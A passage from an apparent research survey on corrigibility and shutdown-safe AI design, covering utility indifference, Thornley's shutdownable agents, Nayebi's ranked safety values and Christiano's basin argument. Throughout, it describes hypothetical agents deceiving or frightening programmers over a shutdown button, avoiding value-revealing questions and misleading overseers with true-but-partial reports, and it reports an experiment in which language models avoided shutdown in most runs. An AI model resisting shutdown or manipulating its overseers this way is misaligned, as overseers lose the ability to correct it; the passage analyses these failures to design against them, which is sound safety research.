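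In the comments on *The formal goal is a pointer*, a reader asks how to prevent a catastrophic mistake by an AI that doesn't yet fully understand its values but is confident enough to act. The essay's author suggests adapting Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle", roughly that an AI shouldn't do anything its user would expect to make matters worse. The adaptation would need new mathematics, because the original principle refers directly to the user's values and beliefs, and QACI was designed to avoid such references.

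In the same exchange, the author and the reader disagree about whose reflection to trust. The author is 60% confident that nearly everyone, including Mao Zedong and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. The reader wouldn't trust even their own extrapolated values, because a person given control of the universe may come to want different things than they would in an ordinary society. The reader would prefer to design a social process that most people could justifiably trust and point the AI at that. The result would then depend less on one person's character, but the designers would have to specify the process correctly.

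### Where the work stands

None of the three designs has become a working system. The main public texts on QACI date from 2023 and 2024, and they leave important parts unresolved. Leake and Persson describe the properties their hash function needs without fully defining it, mark the rule for combining scores as provisional, and assume there is an AI that can find high-scoring actions. Leake also wants someone who knows more physics to check whether a hostile AI could forge any identifying file by trying every possibility across the branches of a quantum universe.

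The other half of Orthogonal's plan, building an AI that pursues a given formula, is even less certain. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are language models that companies shape through training, and nobody has publicly shown how to make such a model pursue an arbitrary formula. Leake thinks ideas for building an AI that could do this are too dangerous to publish, so progress is hard for outsiders to judge.

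Researchers could test parts of QACI without such an AI. Leake uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, to explain how the search for a file works. Researchers could hide a random file in a small grid, list all the short programs that find it, and count how many still insert a new file correctly. This would measure naive mislocations directly but reveal much less about adversarial ones, because a small grid has no room for an intelligent system that would try to make the search find its own data.

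## Goals that accept correction from outside

The people whose reflection defines an indirect goal can rewrite almost anything except the definition that picks them out. A mistake in that definition need not be permanent if the real authors can still edit it after launch. But an agent that maximises U will normally resist such edits. Designs for corrigible agents try to remove the motive to resist, so that the authors can correct the agent or shut it down and it doesn't try to influence whether they do.

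### What correction requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea of an agent that accepts correction from outside in *Corrigibility*. They required that the agent tolerate an off switch and not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be correctable too.

They studied these demands in a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at a goal, U_N, which they don't trust, and a second goal, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single U that meets five requirements:

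1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. Any agents it builds, including its own successors, also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

Even U_S is hard to write. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it abandoned its machinery at once, but if it had to dismantle everything first, part of it would have to keep running for days.

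Penalties for deception only give the agent another obstacle to get round. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They don't think making the agent uncertain about its goal is enough either. Suppose an agent must maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and has to learn what produces it. It will investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

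### Utility indifference

The obvious way to combine the goals is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but it is hard to decide how much a shutdown should be worth. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 under U_N from working normally, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent could give up 1 unit of utility to reassure them falsely so that they leave the button alone, or to alarm them so that they press it. Either trick works 99% of the time.

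| Action | Chance of a press | Value if shutdown is worth 0 | Value if shutdown is worth 20 | Value with indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Reassure falsely | 1% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Alarm deliberately | 99% | 0.1 | 19.9 | 9 |

When shutdown is worth 0, the agent deceives its programmers to stay on, and when it is worth 20, the agent frightens them into switching it off. Making shutdown worth exactly 10 would work here, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If it came to expect 30 from normal work, it would again gain by falsely reassuring its programmers.

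Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way to keep the two cases level. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. The AI has every reason to gain control of the person or the explosives, unless it is indifferent to whether the detonator works. Soares and colleagues write a version of his idea as

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

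$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

where a₁ is what the agent does before it learns about the button, o is what it then observes, and a₂ is what it does next. The correction f cancels whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down and replaces it with what it would have expected from carrying on. Every first action is then worth the same whether or not anybody presses. In the table, normal work is worth 10 and both tricks are worth 9, so the agent works normally.

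The paper proves that this agent will not sacrifice any U_N, however little, to change the chance of a press. Once somebody presses, no later action can change f, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down. Neither result depends on U_N being a good goal.

### How indifference fails

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for such a design: the agent should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent a press, and should not want to cause one. The formula doesn't achieve the first. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would lower U_N by 0.1. Without this feature, a shutdown would score −1,000 on U_S, because the machines would carry on. But f would then rise by 1,000 to compensate. Leaving the feature out is therefore worth 10 and including it 9.9, so the agent leaves it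 out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in U_N and however bad the failed shutdown.

The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It would bet 1,000 to win 1 that the button would stay unpressed, even if a press were nearly certain.

A stranger result is that the agent may use a press to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will be worth 10 on U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected value is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it. It could also try to change the programmers if it expected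 them to shut it down after good luck.

### Agents that steer what they learn

Designers may want to change the goal gradually by teaching the agent, which gives the agent another opportunity to interfere. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an agent that gives equal probability to two theories, that cake is good and that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts.

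Suppose an agent can either make one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the good outcome, and it can ask which one is before it acts. If it judges its future actions by its present values, it gives each cake and each death a value of one half. Causing three deaths without asking is then worth 1.5. Asking is worth an average of only 1, because the answer might lead the agent to make one cake instead, so it doesn't ask. A better design judges each future by the values that the agent will have reason to hold in that future. Asking is then worth an average of 2, because the agent will either make one cake when cake is good or cause three deaths when death is good.

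Even the better agent can go wrong if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that people will say "cake". Asking is worth 1, since it will bake one cake and value it fully. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So the agent avoids asking. If it could make three cakes or only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give something up to get the answer it wanted.

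Armstrong removes this incentive by requiring that no action should shift the agent's values in a direction it can predict. Write P(C_u) for the probability that u is the correct goal. For every goal u, every action a and every fact h, the agent's values must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C_u \mid h, a)\big] = P(C_u \mid h)$$

A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's evidence will make rain seem more likely should raise the probability of rain today. Likewise, an agent that knows people will answer "cake" if asked should already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

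The condition has to hold given every fact h because information about values can be tied to facts. Suppose the agent can produce either cakes or deaths. One is easy, so it can produce three, and the other is hard, so it can produce only one, but it doesn't yet know which is which. It expects 1.5 if it learns nothing about values. If it expects somebody to tell it that "the good option is the hard one", it expects to get only 1, so it avoids hearing this. Its average confidence in cake would be 50% either way, so a condition on that average alone would miss the problem.

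Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full condition, and suspects that it may be too strong. He therefore also adapts indifference to changes of goal. When the authors replace u with v, the agent's utility becomes

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{change succeeds}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{change blocked}]$$

plus a constant from earlier changes. The agent pursues u wholeheartedly until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by hurrying or blocking it. But it will also sacrifice anything v values for a tiny gain in u just before the change, and it has no reason to protect the machinery that makes changes possible. It might dismantle a button for spare parts. The design therefore removes one motive for resisting correction without supplying any motive to help.

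### Agents that don't care how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. He defines a trajectory as the course of events until the agent receives a shutdown signal, and proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent can prefer five paperclips to four if both trajectories end at noon, but it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight.

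In his main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to run for longer.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping early | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if it stops early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each trajectory length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. Resisting would give up that paperclip only to shift probability between lengths, and the agent has no preference between them. Thornley compares resisting to bribing an ice-cream seller to bias a prize wheel when you have no favourite among its flavours.

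The general proof shows that if an agent never makes sacrifices to shift probability between lengths, it never resists when resisting would require such a sacrifice. Thornley thinks it nearly always would, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its other aims. He discusses two kinds of exception. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. Having several separate buttons would make this much less likely. The agent might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make far more paperclips if it survives. Thornley expects such an agent to put as few resources as possible into resisting, which would usually make its resistance ineffective.

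This design avoids a fault of utility indifference. The indifferent agent acts as if shutdown will never happen, while Thornley's acts as if it cannot change when shutdown will happen, so it can still make sensible plans. In the full version, the agent adds up an option's expected utility for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. For example, suppose it can earn its user either $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option earns $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of 2. The second earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second.

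*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reward function for training agents in this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that agents trained with it in small grid worlds scored close to the maximum for pursuing their goals and for showing no preference about how long they ran before shutdown.

Thorstad objects that those scores leave out a loss. In one of his grids, an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five and collect an extra coin. A fully neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long runs, and gets a perfect score because it collects every coin available in the time it has. It would still choose at random if the longer run offered a million coins.

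Thornley gives an example with a similar drawback. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Either way it earns another $100 if it keeps running, but theft makes an early shutdown 99% likely. Stealing earns $1 more whether the agent is shut down early or keeps running, and the agent has no preference about how long it runs, so it steals. Working would bring in about $100 on average, and stealing only $3. Thornley replies that people can still switch the agent off and retrain it to dislike theft. On his view, only the lack of preference about length has to be right the first time, and people can fix everything else later. This greatly reduces what they must get right, but it assumes that an agent so willing to risk shutdown does nothing irreversible before somebody presses the button. The definition of the shutdown signal must also be right from the start.

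The coin-toss problem also remains in a weaker form. Thornley's agent may build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if things turn out well. It does this only if it can commit itself before it learns the outcome, and Thornley expects the drawbacks of doing so to deter it in most cases.

Thorstad also questions whether such a drastic remedy is necessary. An earlier theorem of Thornley's shows that agents under certain conditions will try to prevent shutdown if they expect to do better by continuing. One condition is that they don't care for its own sake whether they have interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad points out that, as in the off-switch game, a shutdown request is evidence about what people want, and that an agent that respects people's wishes would also mind defying the request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in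 the street but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely. It is less useful to a designer, because whether the agent respects people's wishes depends on the part of U that might be wrong.

### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) keeps ordinary utilities but gives the agent five, in order of priority: wait for approval before acting, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. For irreversible effects, Nayebi uses a version of attainable utility preservation. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, in which each safety objective outweighs anything the agent could gain from the objectives below it.

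Suppose the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from +1 to −1, which reduces the total by 68. Acting cannot raise the second score, because waiting already keeps the switch working. The most the agent could gain from the other objectives is 44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding side effects, and 2 from the task if its value runs from −1 to +1. These add up to 67, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-step game always defers, preserves the switch and tells the truth, even if the person makes mistakes.

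When a neural network has to learn the objectives, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the network's error. In the theorem, this error is the largest over all possible histories, but training usually makes errors small only on average. The ranking also magnifies errors in the highest-ranked objectives. With the weights above, an error in the deference score equal to 3% of its range would outweigh the whole value of the task.

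The guarantee for agents that act repeatedly is much narrower. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big)$$

where the α's are the weights, B is the largest possible task value and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than four times α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that meets it gives almost no weight to anything more than a step or two ahead, and long-term plans are where resistance to shutdown would be most useful. Nayebi also bounds the gradual loss of human control, but over 100 steps this bound allows a 99.5% chance of losing control completely.

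Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent need not be beneficial. It may wait, tell the truth and do what its overseer approves, and still produce a bad outcome. The one-step result that people end up better off assumes a vigilant overseer, who always switches the agent off when they should expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

### Correction as the only goal

Thornley's agent and Nayebi's both have a task that can conflict with letting people intervene. In 2024, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed removing this conflict by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would fetch coffee when asked, but only because obeying is part of keeping a particular person in control. It would have no separate goal of getting coffee that it might protect from correction.

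This approach depends entirely on how corrigibility is defined. Harms sketched a measure of a person's power, which he did not present as complete. It takes how well things go by the person's values when they act on those values, and subtracts how well things would go if they had acted on different ones. Suppose the two figures are 8 and 5, so the person's power is 3. An agent could raise the first figure to 10 by being helpful, which would increase the person's power to 5. But it could instead lower the second to −100 by arranging for disaster to follow if the person had wanted something else, which would increase their power to 108. This is an ordinary formalisation error in a goal meant to make such errors correctable. Harms has since acknowledged serious flaws in his proposal, including the danger of optimising this kind of formula.

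### Can a rough version improve itself?

A designer might not need a perfect definition if an approximate one tends to improve. In a 2017 essay, Christiano argued that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". An agent that roughly wants what its designers want will see that they want to find its mistakes, so it will point mistakes out, keep its designers informed and help them build a more corrigible successor. An agent with slightly wrong ideas about beauty or justice has no similar reason to improve those ideas.

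As a simple model, let e₀ be the initial error and suppose that each revision multiplies whatever error remains by a factor k. After n revisions the error is

$$e_n = k^n e_0$$

Suppose each revision multiplies the error in the goal by a factor k. If k is 0.5, ten revisions reduce the error to less than a thousandth of its original size. If k is 1.1, because the agent hides a few more faults than its authors find, ten revisions make the error 2.6 times as large. Christiano claims that k is below one for any agent that starts close enough to being corrigible.

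The starting point matters if a worse agent is also less helpful. Suppose each revision multiplies the error by k, and k is 0.5 plus the current error. An error of 0.4 then shrinks towards zero, through 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, while an error of 0.6 grows to 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97. The basin ends at 0.5, but nobody could measure that boundary in a real agent, and agents just inside and just outside it would behave almost identically at first. Revisions can also add mistakes. If each one halves the old error and adds 0.05, the error settles at 0.1 rather than zero.

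One objection is that the error has several parts, and some may never shrink. An agent may learn quickly which reports its authors find useful but have a wrong idea of who its authors are, or of what counts as their decision. If no revision touches that part, each revision multiplies its error by exactly one. Worse, the agent will help to correct itself according to its own understanding of correction. The agent that drugged people to satisfy them failed in this way, because it was willing to learn about everything except the mistake in how it learned.

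Yudkowsky doubts that the basin is broad. He has argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running. If so, a more capable agent may find reasons to resist correction that a weaker one overlooked, and a factor of 0.5 measured on today's system is weak evidence about its successor. An agent can also start to resist without becoming more capable if it grows confident in its view of what people want, as in fully updated deference.

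Experiments with language models give the claim modest support. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from an unclear instruction, an error that the people writing instructions can find and fix. But these models are now old, the task was harmless, and the experiment didn't reward models for hiding their resistance.

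The basin argument therefore seems right about visible errors, as long as the agent's authors can still check its work. The agent still needs a sound core, which must at least identify the authors, recognise a real correction and leave open the channel for corrections.

### The case against a fixed specification

*The Specification Trap*, which Austin Spizzirri published in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, places the fault earlier, in the decision to use a fixed specification at all. It combines three older arguments. The first is that facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. The second is that some human values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. The third is that a capable system changes the world, so the concepts in its goal stop fitting it.

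The paper illustrates the last point with consent. At the time of training, "get consent" means getting a user's explicit approval. Later, an assistant becomes part of people's lives, and they trust it so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval no longer reliably reflects free choice, but the original rule doesn't distinguish the two because nobody needed the distinction when they wrote it.

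Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, designers can handle conflicting values by keeping several objectives, but somebody still has to choose between them whenever the system acts, and behaviour alone doesn't show how to choose. Regular retraining isn't enough, since it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri recommends systems that keep revising both their values and the concepts they use to express them, through continued contact with people.

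This is a good argument against relying on a goal that nobody can change. It also shows that authors need to be able to change what the goal's terms mean, an ability that most of the designs above leave out. A shutdown button or a new utility function lets them change only what the agent pursues. In the example of consent, raising the weight on approval would make matters worse.

Spizzirri shows that known remedies conflict, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove every fixed specification fails. Somebody may still find a remedy that works. The paper also doesn't estimate how much harm an imperfect specification would do. A goal that becomes slightly out of date between monthly revisions may do little harm, and a safety rule can exclude the worst outcomes without ranking liberty against equality. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside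 supervision.

A system that revises its own values also needs something fixed, because its designers have to specify some way to distinguish learning from manipulation or drift. Spizzirri acknowledges both dangers, and adds that whatever people use to monitor such a system could itself become a closed specification. Self-rewriting extrapolation has the same difficulty, because the first version determines which rewrites are accepted.

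### Mistaken, manipulated and slow authors

Accepting correction helps only if the corrections are good, since an agent that is perfectly indifferent to changes in its goal will adopt a bad goal as readily as a good one. Most bad revisions do limited harm because the developers can reverse them, but a revision that accidentally removes the agent's willingness to accept further revisions is final. If each revision has a 1% chance of doing this, the agent has only a 37% chance of still being correctable after 100 of them. The developers therefore have good reason to make few changes to the code that makes the agent accept revisions, and to treat them differently from changes to the task.

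Manipulation is harder to exclude, since an agent can influence its authors without lying. The agent that manages an electricity grid could report that outages have fallen by 40% and leave out that it loosened the safety limits. The report would be true, so it would receive the maximum on Nayebi's truthfulness score. An agent with no preference about when it stops won't give up anything to delay its shutdown, but it may still mislead people to get more money or equipment, which could make them less likely to press the shutdown button. Indifference to shutdown removes one reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't make the agent care whether they understand what it is doing.

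The people who specified the goal can also correctly identify an error but act too late. Suppose an agent does one unit of harm on the first day and twice as much on each following day. If they take a week to notice and stop it, the total is 127 units, and if they take two weeks, it is 16,383. Requiring approval before every action avoids this delay but limits the agent to the speed at which people can review its plans. Reviewers will be tempted to approve plans in bulk, and approving everything provides no protection.
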